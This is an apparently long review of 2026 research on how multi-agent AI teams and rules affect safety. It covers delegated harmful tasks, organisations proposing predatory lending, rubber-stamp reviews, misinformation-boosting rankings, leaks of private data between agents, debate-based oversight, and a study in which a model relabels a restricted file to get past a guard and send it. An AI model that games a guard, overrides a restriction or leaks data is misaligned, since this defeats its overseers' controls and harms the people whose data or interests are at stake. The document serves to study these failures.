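Among the five other models, GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of harmful browser tasks in any design, and Claude Sonnet 4 at most 7%. Two models with weaker safety training completed many more when Hagag and colleagues divided the work between two specialists. Qwen3-VL's rate rose from 9% to 40%, and Llama 70B's from 27% to 42%. Models that recognise harm from part of a task seem to be less affected when they cannot see the rest.

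GPT-5.4's low completion rate does not count the harm done in tasks it left unfinished. When an orchestrator gave a detailed plan to one executor in the browser, the system completed 3% of the harmful tasks but took at least one harmful action in another 25%. The figures for a single GPT-5.4 agent were 0% and 3%. If the first harmful action sends an email or moves money, stopping before the end may not prevent much of the harm.

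GPT-5.4 completed at most 1.2% of the harmful coding tasks. On the desktop, it completed 11.4% of them alone, 15.9% with simple delegation and 6.8% with four specialists. These figures represent only five, seven and three tasks, so they do not establish which design is safest. Newer models may behave differently, so a company would need to test the model and design it plans to use.

### Organisations with a profit goal

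A team of agents may choose a harmful way to carry out a legitimate request, even if every agent refuses openly harmful ones. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations are More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*, studied 12 business tasks that create an incentive to do this. Most of their tests used Claude Opus 4.1.

Ten tasks involve an AI consultancy, and each is modelled on conduct, such as discriminatory lending, that led a US federal agency to take action. Agents with different roles exchange emails, search the web and analyse costs, and a communication director writes the final proposal. The other two tasks are software projects. One is a news recommender that should attract views without spreading misinformation. The other decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and should keep the cost per patient low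 without missing cases.

Seven models from different developers graded each consultancy proposal from 1 to 7 on business value and on ethics. The ethics grades used principles from Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. For the software projects, Shen and colleagues measured results such as view counts and the share of misinformation. They converted all the scores to a scale from 0 to 1.

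In every task, the organisation scored higher on business and lower on ethics than the single agent. Shen and colleagues describe the lending task in a summary of their work, *AI Organizations Can Be More Effective but Less Aligned than Individual Agents*. A bank wanted more profit from consumer loans, and its most profitable customers were often poorer households that kept refinancing. The single agent refused to target these households and proposed programmes to improve customers' finances, which scored 0.1 on business and 1.0 on ethics. The organisation proposed finding customers through low-income zip codes and offering them automatic refinancing, which scored 0.8 on business and 0.35 on ethics.

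Some of this trade-off comes from the grading. The business criteria penalize a proposal that replaces the client's problem with a more ethical one, so the single agent's answer was bound to score poorly on them. That rule does not affect the ethics scores, which were 2.92 points higher for single agents on the original seven-point scale across the ten consultancy tasks. Single agents refused more often, and refusals scored close to the maximum, but the gap was still 2.27 points after Shen and colleagues removed every refusal.

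Shen and colleagues recruited people online to rate 74 proposals without knowing which system had written them. The raters judged each proposal by what would happen if a company followed it, so cautious wording earned no credit. On a scale from 0 to 1, they gave single agents an average of 0.72 and organisations 0.38. The model graders' averages for the same proposals showed a similar difference, at 0.85 and 0.42. Only one person rated each proposal, so we cannot tell from this study how much people would agree with one another.

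### Objections that nobody has to answer

The transcripts suggest that dividing the work narrowed what agents thought about. Agents with broad roles in the consultancy raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow jobs, such as financial projections or web searches, did their part without considering the ethics. The single agent, which worked on the whole problem, almost always discussed the ethics.

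Raising a concern often had little effect. Some agents ignored colleagues' emails about ethics and then left those colleagues out of later messages. Others kept the questionable plan and added safeguards for the company. The lending proposal, for example, included a documentation programme to justify the plan to regulators. An agent can email the communication director about a problem, but cannot stop the proposal by doing so. A designer could let one agent block proposals by adding an approval gate. Shen and colleagues name monitor agents and organisation-wide constraints as possible remedies, but leave them to future work.

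Adding a reviewer does not guarantee that anyone checks the right thing. In the software teams, reviewers tended to run existing tests and approve the work without comparing it with their own. In one run of the news task, an agent devised a strategy that maximised misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had already written a more balanced algorithm but approved the strategy anyway. Two approvals can reduce errors only if the reviewers examine the part that could be wrong. (Whether a reviewer does better without seeing the writer's reasoning is a separate question, which other experiments address.)

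In another run, one agent wrote documentation about limiting misinformation while a second agent wrote code that ranked articles higher if they seemed more likely to be false. Misinformation made up 88% of the organisation's top 50 recommendations, compared with 20% of the single agent's. The organisation's list had 4.1 million views and the single agent's had 2.7 million. The ranking rule may have been a mistake, since it contradicted the team's own documentation. A guard that measured misinformation in the finished list could have caught it. That guard would also have rejected the single agent's list, because the task limited misinformation to 5%.

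These accounts come from reading transcripts. They show that reviewers and objectors can fail, but not how much worse the organisations would have been without them.

### When organisation matters and when the model does

Shen and colleagues also generated 90 consultancies with 3 to 16 agents and different hierarchies, roles and email links. These choices made little difference to the scores, which depended more on the share of agents whose prompts encouraged them to ignore ethics. Hagag and colleagues found that topology had much larger effects, perhaps because their topologies also determined which agents saw the user's request, whereas the email links in a consultancy mainly determine who can discuss the work.

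Ethics scores depended more on whether the work was divided than on how many agents shared it. In the software tasks, single Opus 4.1 agents scored about 0.95, while teams of two, four and eight agents all scored roughly 0.75 to 0.85.

Replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had evaluated specifically for safety as an agent, had a larger effect on some tasks. The table shows the organisation's score minus the single agent's:

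| Task | Ethics, Opus 4.1 | Ethics, Opus 4.5 | Business, Opus 4.1 | Business, Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | −0.48 | −0.05 | +0.55 | +0.06 |
| News recommender | −0.14 | −0.14 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Sepsis treatment | −0.15 | −0.01 | +0.16 | +0.01 |

Better behaviour by individual agents nearly closed the ethics gap between the organisation and the single agent in the consultancy and sepsis tasks. The organisation's business advantage also nearly disappeared, so a company would have little reason to run several agents. In the news task, the single agent and the organisation became more ethical by the same amount, so the gap did not change.

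Results for other models were mixed. Claude Sonnet 4 had similar gaps to Opus 4.1. GPT-4.1 scored poorly on ethics with or without a team, and GPT-5-mini's organisations often failed because the agents formatted their emails incorrectly. When Shen and colleagues graded the GPT models against principles from OpenAI's own specification, they found a gap in only some scenarios, including the lending one.

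### Teams without fixed roles

A designer could avoid narrow roles by letting the agents organise themselves. *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* (Pappu, El and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such teams can make use of a member who knows more than the others. Four agents discussed a problem for four rounds and then voted.

In one exercise, each team ranked 15 items by their usefulness after a crash on the Moon, and one agent on the team had NASA's reasons for the correct ranking. Teams of Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o-mini agents made errors about 79% larger than that agent made alone. Telling the teams who the expert was did not help, even after the researchers had optimised the prompt to encourage deference. Studies have found that human teams usually match their expert's performance once they know who the expert is.

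The conversations show why the AI teams failed. When the expert explained why it would not move a heating unit up the list, another agent proposed a compromise position. Errors were larger in teams that compromised more and smaller in teams whose members deferred to the expert.

The paper also gives large gaps for stronger models on five question-answering benchmarks, but these gaps need careful reading:

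| Benchmark | Team | Best single model | Team told the expert | At least one member right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | 86.0% | 86.5% | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| GPQA Diamond | 76.0% | 78.0% | 83.0% | 88.8% |
| SimpleQA | 51.0% | 52.0% | 60.0% | 62.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 28.0% | 29.0% | 36.0% | 47.5% |
| MATH-500 | 63.0% | 73.5% | 75.0% | 79.0% |

Pappu and colleagues report that teams fell short by 6.3% to 41.1%, but this is relative to the last column, which gives the result if someone always picked a correct member when there was one. The teams were at most two percentage points behind the best single model on four benchmarks, each with only 100 questions. Teams that were told who the expert was beat the best single model on four of the five benchmarks. A designer could not normally tell them this, because the experimenters identified the expert separately for each question from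 the models' actual performance.

Pappu and colleagues compared teams of two, four and eight agents in the ranking exercises and found that larger teams made worse use of their expert. *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (2026) reports that interaction between agents can magnify a model's biases, create new ones or reverse its preferences, and that these effects do not grow in proportion to the number of agents. Results from a test with four agents may therefore not predict how a system with forty will behave.

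Compromise helps a team when one member is malicious. When Pappu and colleagues gave one agent the worst possible ranking and told it to sabotage the team, the team's result barely changed. No member had expert knowledge in this test, so it does not show whether a team can listen to an expert while resisting a saboteur.

Pappu and colleagues conclude that current teams probably need explicit roles and workflows. In the invoice system, three agents that prefer a compromise could outvote a fraud specialist. If the designer lets the specialist hold a payment, the specialist doesn't have to persuade the others. The designer must then accept the risk that this one agent is wrong or compromised.

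### How often roles cause failures

Role problems can arise without an attacker or an ethical conflict. In *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025) examined 1,642 records of work by seven multi-agent systems, which ran on models that are now old. They sorted the failures into 14 types, a scheme they call MAST. System design accounted for 44.2% of failures, problems between agents for 32.3% and poor checking of results for 23.5%.

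Agents that disobeyed their role specification accounted for only 1.5% of failures, compared with 11.8% for agents that disobeyed the task instructions. The 1.5% does not include failures caused by a designer's poor choice of roles, which can also matter. When Cemri and colleagues changed one system to give a particular role the final say, the system's success rate rose by 9.4% with the same model.

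The figures on checking support the transcripts from the software teams. Incorrect checks accounted for 9.1% of failures, incomplete or missing checks for 8.2%, and stopping too early for 6.2%. *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) proposes that ordinary software should track the work, decide when it is complete and verify the results, while the model only reasons about causes. This can prevent an agent from declaring success too soon, provided the designer can specify what counts as success.

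MAST's percentages may not apply to agents from different organisations. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that the systems in the MAST study shared an orchestrator and a workspace. When each agent keeps its own context, failures such as losing the shared conversation history do not arise, but others do, such as agents never discovering what another agent can do or colluding to break the system's rules.

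### Whether one agent with the same effort would do better

A team usually makes more calls to its model than a single agent does. If the team performs better, the reason may be the extra computation rather than the division of roles. A fair comparison is therefore with a single agent that can use as much computation as the team.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares a single agent with a team of agents on questions that require several facts, limiting the number of tokens (small pieces of text) that each system may use for thinking. With 1,000 tokens, a single Gemini 2.5 Flash agent answered 55.1% of questions correctly and a team working in sequence answered 50.7%. With 10,000 tokens, the single agent scored 54.7% and the team 51.6%. The team did clearly better only at the smallest limit, 100 tokens, where it scored 46.2% and the single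 agent 33.3%. At that limit, the team also wrote almost four times as many words as the single agent outside the thinking limit, so it may have done much of its reasoning in its answers. The paper notes that matching the systems' token use exactly is difficult because the reported token counts are unreliable.

The measured advantage of a team also depends on the single-agent method it is compared with. *PACE* (2026) re-examines earlier results in which teams beat one agent's single attempt in 42% of comparisons. They won only 25% when the agent answered several times and took its most common answer, a method called self-consistency. The second comparison favours the single agent because it uses the best self-consistency score from several experiments. In another set of results, two multi-agent methods beat self-consistency by 1.3 and 2.7 percentage points at comparable computing effort. Teams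 can therefore outperform a single agent, but comparing them with a single attempt is likely to exaggerate their advantage.

Extra effort is a less convincing explanation of the safety results. Shen and colleagues gave their single agents additional rounds of work and had them simulate a discussion, yet the ethics gap remained. Hagag and colleagues did not equalise effort, but dividing the work reduced harm in one setup and increased it in another, which more model calls alone cannot explain. A GPT-4o orchestrator that called its executor for every browser action did less harm than a single agent, while an orchestrator with specialists did much more.

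## Experiments that change what each participant can see

Withholding information prevents an agent from leaking a secret or a reviewer from copying a colleague's verdict. But a participant who sees only part of a task may fail to notice a harm, as the browser specialists did in Hagag and colleagues' tests, and a group can decide badly if nobody has all the facts. Giving every agent the full history is not a reliable solution, since it had mixed effects in the same tests. Other experiments have varied more precisely what a checker, a group member, a colleague or a judge can see.

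### A checker with the sources and a critic without them

Waites (2026), in *Artificial Organisations*, describes a system built at the University of Southampton that writes documents from source material. Three of its agents do most of the work:

- The Composer writes a draft from the sources and revises it after feedback.
- The Corroborator compares the draft with the sources and sends it back if any claim lacks support.
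- The Critic reads the draft and the assignment, but not the sources, and gives a score from 0 to 100. The Composer keeps revising until the score reaches 85.

Only an agent with the sources can tell whether they support a claim. But an agent that knows the sources may overlook gaps in the argument because it can fill them in itself. The Critic has no tool for retrieving the sources, so it has to judge the text as an ordinary reader would.

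Across 474 small projects, the Corroborator judged that 381 of 733 documents (52%) contained at least one unsupported claim. Waites had no expert panel to confirm these verdicts. A checker that decided at random would also produce a nearly even split, which the paper treats as a sign of genuine quality control. Some rejected claims were true. For example, the Corroborator rejected six drafts in a row about the system's own features, partly because the documentation left some features out. Better documentation solved the problem.

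The Critic's scores rose by an average of 24.9 points in the 98 projects with complete records. Some of this rise is built into the design, because the Composer must keep revising until the score is high enough.

In one project, the task was impossible. The Composer had to summarise the themes of a body of research, but its only source was a list of search results with titles, authors and short extracts. It made five attempts:

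| Attempt | What the Composer did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Invented themes | Rejected by the Corroborator |
| 2 | Pointed out the problem and asked for clarification | Rejected by the Corroborator |
| 3 | Listed the search results | 28 from the Critic |
| 4 | Refused to invent themes and offered four alternatives | 85 from the Critic |
| 5 | Developed the refusal into a plan for avoiding such tasks | 92 from the Critic |

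Waites says nobody instructed the refusal, but the Composer's prompt forbids fabrication and the Critic's scores rewarded an open refusal. The system was also drafting the paper, so it could read the paper's theory about institutions. In the university's record of an early draft, Waites adds that the system itself asked for a case study of this kind. However, an earlier project without access to the theory showed a similar progression.

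No project ran without the separation, so the results cannot show whether hiding the sources from the Critic helped. Waites therefore calls for controlled trials that compare the system with a single agent doing every job, and with a version in which agents can open the sources but are told not to. The second comparison would test blocking access against only forbidding it. Waites also calls for trials with other models and other kinds of work, because every project used Claude 4.5 models to write documents under a person's supervision.

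*The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) varied what one AI judge saw as it looked for errors in answers. When the judge saw the question and the answer but no source, it wrongly flagged 54% of correct answers. It flagged 20% when it saw only the answer, and 15% when it had the source. The paper suggests that the question led the judge to form its own answer and then flag anything that differed from it. Without the source, the judge also found only 53% of the errors on questions that demand a complete answer, compared with 71% on other questions.

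### Groups that have to pool their facts

Psychologists use hidden-profile tasks to study how groups share information. Each member receives a private fact and some common facts that favour a wrong answer. The right answer becomes clear only when the group combines the private facts, but nobody knows that the others have different information.

*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) gives an example in which four agents choose where to evacuate. All four know that West City has supplies, East Town has shelter and a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire has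 blocked the truck. Together, these facts rule out West City and East Town, leaving North Hill, which can also be reached by road.

On three such tasks, people chose correctly 12.5% of the time before discussion and 38.5% afterwards, compared with 60.4% for people who had all the facts from the start. GPT-4.1 agents went from 0.8% to 23.3%, compared with 73.3% for agents that had all the facts. Discussion helped both groups, but for the AI agents it closed less than half of the gap between their accuracy before discussion and their accuracy with all the facts.

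Li and colleagues then built HiddenBench, a set of 65 tasks, and tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba and Meta. After discussion, groups were right 30.1% of the time on average, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. Groups using Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, at 67.1%, but the same model with all the facts reached 98.1%. More capable models did not reliably do better in groups. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had the largest gap between group accuracy and accuracy with all the facts, at 75 percentage points.

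Li and colleagues chose most of the tasks from a pool of 200 candidates, keeping only those that GPT-4.1 usually solved with all the facts and usually failed without them. This selection built in the gap before discussion, so these figures do not show how often groups fail in ordinary work. The useful result is that discussion closed little of that gap.

The agents might have failed to share their facts or failed to use the facts they heard. To find out which, Li and colleagues changed how the discussion worked on 18 of the tasks:

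| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| Another agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Each agent shares one or two facts and a reason the favourite may be wrong, then weighs the evidence before voting | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Software adds all of an agent's facts to its first message | 92.6% | 98.2% |

The agents could nearly always use the facts once they had them, so the main problem was getting them to share. Instructions helped less than changes to the procedure. On the original three tasks, telling GPT-4.1 agents that their information might differ raised accuracy to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%. As with permissions, a designer who needs agents to share a fact should probably have software send it.

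Discussion raised accuracy by 34.8 points in groups of three but by only 0.6 points in groups of seven, although the larger groups had different tasks. Adding one agent that always disagreed raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23.3% to 49.2% but lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 88.9% to 30.6%. A designer would therefore need to test such a change on the model in use.

Later work has found that sharing information is not always enough. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) cites an experiment in which an AI facilitator got human groups to share more information, but their decisions did not improve. In *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026), each agent gives a private answer and a public one, and chooses which of its documents to show the others. The paper reports that discussion helps less when agents keep their disagreement private.

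### Private data in messages between agents

Telling every agent everything would solve most HiddenBench tasks, but it would also spread private data. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) measured where such data goes. In one workflow it examined, a scheduling agent sent another agent the patient's complete medical record, then gave the user a harmless appointment confirmation, so checking only the confirmation would have missed the leak.

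The benchmark has 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario contains 29 private fields, and the task requires three of them. El Yagoubi and colleagues ran each scenario on five models, both with a single agent and with a team of a coordinator and a worker. They counted a leak whenever an unneeded field appeared in the final output, a message between agents or the team's shared memory.

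Over 4,979 pairs of runs, the teams leaked less than single agents in their final outputs (27.2% of runs against 43.2%). But 68.8% of the team runs leaked data in messages between agents, and 46.7% in shared memory. Every model leaked more in messages than in final outputs:

| Model | Leak in final output | Leak in messages | Clean output, leak elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.3% | 28.1% | 24.8% |
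| GPT-4o | 17.2% | 76.8% | 59.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 41.2% | 75.3% | 34.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 26.9% | 67.8% | 41.3% |
| Mistral Large | 47.5% | 96.2% | 48.7% |

In 41.7% of all runs, the agents leaked data internally but the final output was clean. Since 68.9% of runs had a leak somewhere, a check of final outputs would miss about 60% of the runs with leaks. The paper reports the share of violations missed as 41.7%, but that figure is a share of all runs.

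A leak in this sense can occur without a breach. Sending a colleague's agent a medical record that the task doesn't need is a leak even if the record never leaves the organisation. Sharing it still gives an attacker who controls one agent, or who can read the logs, more to steal.

The leak rate also varies with the test. When El Yagoubi and colleagues tried four popular agent frameworks on a smaller sample without attackers, 28–35% of runs leaked through messages. They attribute the higher rate in the main experiment to attacks, but runs without an attacker in that experiment leaked just as often, at 69.3%. Something else, such as the choice of tasks, must explain the difference.

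Common defences did little to reduce internal leaks. On another set of tasks without attackers, filtering the final output cut leaks in the output from 48% to 1% but left internal leaks at 31%. A prompt that asked agents to protect privacy cut output leaks to 19%, but internal leaks only to 29%. In 120 scenarios, a guard that removed unneeded fields from messages and memory cut internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%, while the share of tasks completed fell from 78.6% to 73.9%. When El Yagoubi and colleagues instead blocked all sharing of sensitive data in 50 other scenarios, agents completed only 35–65% of tasks.

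The five models are now old, but newer ones also leak. *AgentCIScope* (2026) reports a leakage rate of 32.5% for Claude Opus 5 running in Claude Code, rising to 46.0% over repeated runs. GPT-6 Astra's rate was 36.9% in one framework and 45.0% in another, so leakage depends on the surrounding software as well as the model. In *Capable but Careless* (2026), agents that completed most of their tasks leaked in 14.0% (Claude Opus 4.7) to 98.3% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) of attempts. Neither study measures leakage in messages between agents separately, so they cannot show whether the gap AgentLeak found has narrowed.

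*PrivacyFlow* (2026) found that most leaks happen when an agent completes its task but tells the recipient more than it should, so tests of task completion will not reveal them. In *PiSAs*, Gupta, Mohammadi Sepahvand and colleagues (2026) point out that when several people share a system, information that suits the task may still be off limits to one of them. Their benchmark therefore labels each fact with the people who may see it.

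An agent that knows a secret may also give it away despite trying to keep it. In an example from *Can You Keep a Secret?* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 had to write a story without revealing the word "lighthouse". It wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens, and the first guess was correct. Withholding the secret from the agent avoids this risk.

### Judges who cannot read what the debaters have read

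Debate is a proposed method for supervising an AI system that knows more than its supervisor. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a person or a weaker model chooses between them. Researchers often compare it with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer, which may be wrong.

Many early experiments gave the debaters a text that the judge could not see. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), the debaters argued about questions on a reading passage, and the judge saw only the question, the possible answers and the arguments. The AI judges worked on sets of 400 and 291 questions, and 30 people also acted as judges. Debate and consultancy transcripts had the same 900-word limit so that neither method gave the judge more to read. Judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, and more persuasive debaters improved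 accuracy further.

An opponent can quote evidence that a lone adviser would leave out. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that human judges in an earlier experiment made many errors under consultancy because the adviser obscured the relevant evidence.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that debate's advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage themselves. This suggests that some of the benefit came from retrieving evidence for the judge rather than helping the judge reason. Gains were smaller and less consistent in experiments from 2024 in which judges had the same information as the debaters.

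Elasky and colleagues tested a form of debate in which the judge sees the whole problem. One model proposes a solution, a second criticises or agrees with it, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. They used 976 programming problems and 120 visual puzzles, with five pairs of stronger and weaker models. Compared with consultancy, the critic improved the judge's verdicts in three pairs, including Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5 as the judge, and made no difference in the other two. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at recognising wrong solutions and the judge checked its claims instead of repeating them. A single criticism was as useful as a longer exchange.

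In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) let two AI advisers change their minds instead of defending fixed positions. On expert-level questions, weaker AI judges reached the right answer 62.1% of the time, compared with 49.2% after a standard debate. The method assumes the advisers are honest, so it offers little protection if a fraudster controls one of them.

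Recent studies with human judges have had mixed results. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) tested 68 people on claims about COVID-19. Debate was more helpful than consultancy mainly for the half who already held mainstream scientific views. Sceptics did about equally well with either.

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for experiments on unfamiliar scientific topics. The debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and had no hidden text. Debate raised the human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no significant change (51.3% to 48.8%). The debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. Among AI judges without assigned beliefs, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%,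 a drop that could be due to chance.

Rhetoric can also sway judges. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) concludes that this can happen even when the other side can reply, and suggests asking judges to assess the evidence and logic before they decide.

Carro and colleagues also tested whether judges should see one another's opinions. In one set of tests, each panel had three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, with prompts that gave some copies a true belief about the topic and others a false one. When the judges voted separately, with confident judges' votes counting for more, panels were right 55.3% of the time. When they had to reach a consensus, panels were right 44.0% of the time, and judges in the minority often gave up correct answers. Among human judges, discussion after the debate barely changed accuracy, which stayed at about 62%. For panels of seven AI judges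 that ran on different models, discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%.

### Choosing what to withhold

In these experiments, withholding information was most harmful when it removed evidence that a participant needed for its own decision. A worker can book an appointment without knowing the diagnosis, but a fact-checker needs the source to check a claim. Hiding judges' opinions from one another still leaves each judge with all the evidence, so a designer can hide the opinions until everyone has reached a verdict and then combine the verdicts.

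Participants also need to know that information is missing before they can ask for it. The HiddenBench agents usually didn't know this, and agents in AgentLeak passed on far more than the recipients needed. Letting agents decide what to share is therefore risky. A designer can instead list the fields each role needs and have software deliver those fields and block the rest.

A conflict remains when a decision depends on many private facts. One possible solution is to send all the facts to a single participant that has the authority to decide but few ways to share them. HiddenBench supports part of this idea, since one fully informed agent usually did much better than a group, but none of these experiments tested the whole arrangement.

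In the invoice system, the finance officer could fill this role and see all the evidence, while the payer would receive only the approved draft. A second reviewer would see the same evidence but not the officer's verdict.

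## Experiments that change the rules and how they are enforced

Besides deciding what each participant can see, a designer has to set rules for what participants may do and decide what happens when one of them breaks a rule. Several recent papers argue that groups of agents need well-designed rules and enforcement as well as well-behaved models. Experiments can test this claim by changing only a rule or how the system enforces it.

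### The argument for institutions

In these papers, an institution is a set of rules together with the means of monitoring and enforcing them. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) gives three reasons why training models to behave well is not enough. A model may have learned a goal its developer did not intend. It may treat a safety rule as optional when the rule conflicts with its goal. And agents that each behave well alone may behave harmfully together, as when competing sellers keep prices high without agreeing to. Pierucci and colleagues therefore want designers to ask which environment would make compliance each agent's best choice, whatever its goals.

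Pierucci and colleagues borrow a distinction between norms and rules from Ostrom's work. A norm specifies who must or must not do something, and under what conditions. A rule also specifies a consequence for breaking it. A prompt that forbids price-fixing is only a norm, because nothing happens to an agent that ignores it. To turn norms into rules, Pierucci and colleagues propose a public chart of standings, such as active, warned, fined and suspended. The chart specifies what evidence moves an agent from one standing to another and how the agent can return to good standing. Software outside the agents monitors their actions and applies the penalties.

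If the software detects every violation, a penalty larger than the gain removes the reason to break a rule. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in a companion paper also called *Institutional AI*, allow for violations that the software misses. Breaking a rule then brings no profit on average if

> chance of detection × penalty ≥ gain from breaking the rule.

For a gain of $300 and an even chance of detection, the penalty must be at least $600.

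This reasoning assumes that agents respond to penalties. People also follow rules out of conscience or concern for their reputation. Pierucci and colleagues doubt that agents have any reliable equivalent, so they conclude that institutions for agents should rely on formal penalties alone. But a fine may also have little effect on a model, which has no use for money unless its prompt tells it to earn some.

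In *Multi-Agent AI Systems Need Institutional Design, Not Just Model-Level Alignment*, a position paper for a 2026 workshop at the machine-learning conference ICML, Guzman Piedrahita, Jin and colleagues ask researchers to evaluate the "model-in-institution" instead of the model alone. They are mainly concerned that agents can overuse shared resources, such as computing time, even if each agent is well aligned. They stress that they are not calling for more punishment, and they say penalties should be legitimate, proportionate, reversible and understandable to the agents.

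In *Designing Institutions for Autonomous AI*, Törnberg (2026) warns about copying human institutions, because developers can duplicate or replace an agent, which weakens reputations and makes sanctions harder to enforce. Törnberg therefore treats seven principles from the social sciences as hypotheses to be tested by placing matched groups of agents under different rules.

### One task under six sets of rules

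Abdullah X's study of 5,280 episodes, the first from a research programme called POLIS, is one such experiment. In its main experiment, a planning agent at an organisation called Alpha holds a restricted file. A specialist at Alpha can complete the task, but one at another organisation, Beta, offers a better result. The planner may send the file to Beta only with approval or, in some scenarios, after an authorised procedure removes the sensitive content.

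Sending the file straight to Beta always earned 10 points, and sending it with approval earned 9. Staying inside Alpha earned 10, 8, 5 or 2, depending on the scenario. Breaking the rule therefore gained at most one point over the best permitted option.

Four models each worked through 96 scenarios under six treatments, which gives 384 episodes per treatment:

| Treatment | Rule or check | Realised violations | Completed within the rules |
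|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | The planner hears of no restriction | 46 | 332 |
| Short prompt | A brief rule about boundaries between organisations | 27 | 349 |
| Detailed prompt | A longer rule, which adds that relabelling or summarising a file leaves it restricted | 0 | 365 |
| Detailed prompt with provenance | The longer rule plus the file's original permission | 7 | 359 |
| Label guard | Software checks the file's current label | 22 | 358 |
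| Provenance guard | Software checks the file's original restriction and any later approval | 0 | 367 |

The planner did not know of the restriction in the first row, so the 46 violations there are a baseline rather than disobedience. No violations occurred when staying inside Alpha earned as much as going to Beta, but they occurred in 20.8% of episodes when staying earned only 2 points.

The detailed prompt may have worked better than the short one because it ruled out likely excuses and told the planner to use the internal specialist or request approval instead. More text did not always help, since adding the file's original permission led to seven violations. Work was also left unfinished slightly more often in the two treatments without violations (19 and 17 episodes) than when there was no rule (6 episodes).

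### Why the two zeros differ

With the detailed prompt, the planner never attempted a violation. With the provenance guard, it attempted violations in 51 episodes, and the guard blocked every attempt.

The guard allowed no violations by design, because it checks the same restriction that the experiment uses to define a violation. Like the formal guarantees for guards, this result holds for any planner as long as the software works. No violations occurred with the prompt either, but that result was observed in four models, and Abdullah X calculates that it is compatible with a true violation rate of up to about 1%. In a separate test that reworded the task without changing its meaning, violations occurred in 1.7% of episodes with the detailed prompt and in none with the provenance guard.

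The label guard blocked at least one attempt in 32 episodes but allowed violations in 22. All 22 were in scenarios where an ordinary change to the file, such as a new label, also switched its current permission from forbidden to allowed. In one episode, DeepSeek V3.2 identified that the current policy blocked the transfer to Beta, relabelled the file and sent it. Nobody had told the model to look for a loophole, but its instructions mentioned that the guard checked the file's visible policy. Abdullah X does not treat the episode as evidence of deception and suggests a further test that keeps the guard's workings secret.

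The invoice system would have the same gap if the payer's guard looked for a "verified supplier" tag that the preparer could edit. The guard would need to check the register itself, and the system would need to prevent the preparer from changing the register.

These results do not show that a good prompt is safer than a guard, because the two treatments differed in information as well as enforcement. The detailed prompt told the planner that relabelling does not lift a restriction, while the label guard's instructions left this out. A designer could also combine the detailed prompt with the provenance guard, so that the prompt might prevent most attempts and the guard might block the rest, but the study did not test this combination.

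After a block, the planner kept control and could try something else. With the provenance guard, it then completed the task within the rules in 44 of the 51 episodes and failed to complete it in the other seven. With the label guard, it recovered safely in 22 of 32 episodes, but in eight it later broke the rule. A guard that returns control to the agent therefore has to withstand further attempts after the agent has learned which route is blocked.

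The tasks were small and artificial, with at most six actions each. Only the planner acted in the main experiment, because the episode ended when it handed the file to a capable specialist. The experiment therefore tests how one agent routes work between organisations, not how several agents influence one another.

Under the label guard, DeepSeek V3.2 committed 18 of the 22 violations and Mistral Small 4 the other four, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and GPT-4.1 Mini committed none. In a further test of more capable models on high-conflict scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 still committed violations under the label guard in 25% of episodes and Qwen3 235B in 16.7%, while GPT-4.1 committed none. With the detailed prompt or the provenance guard, all three completed every task without a violation.

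### When a limit becomes a target

A rule can change behaviour through the information it conveys, even if its enforcement stays the same. In another of Abdullah X's experiments, four agents share 100 units of computing capacity. Each agent sees what all four tasks need and requests an amount. Software caps each request at 30 and reduces the requests in proportion if they total more than 100.

Some agents saw the number 30 and others did not. Among agents that needed less than 30, seeing the number raised requests for exactly 30 from 0 to 7 out of 256 when each agent pursued its own principal's payoff, and from 2 to 16 when agents had to maximise everyone's welfare. Both counts fell to zero with a brief added instruction that 30 was a maximum and that agents should request no more than their own task required.

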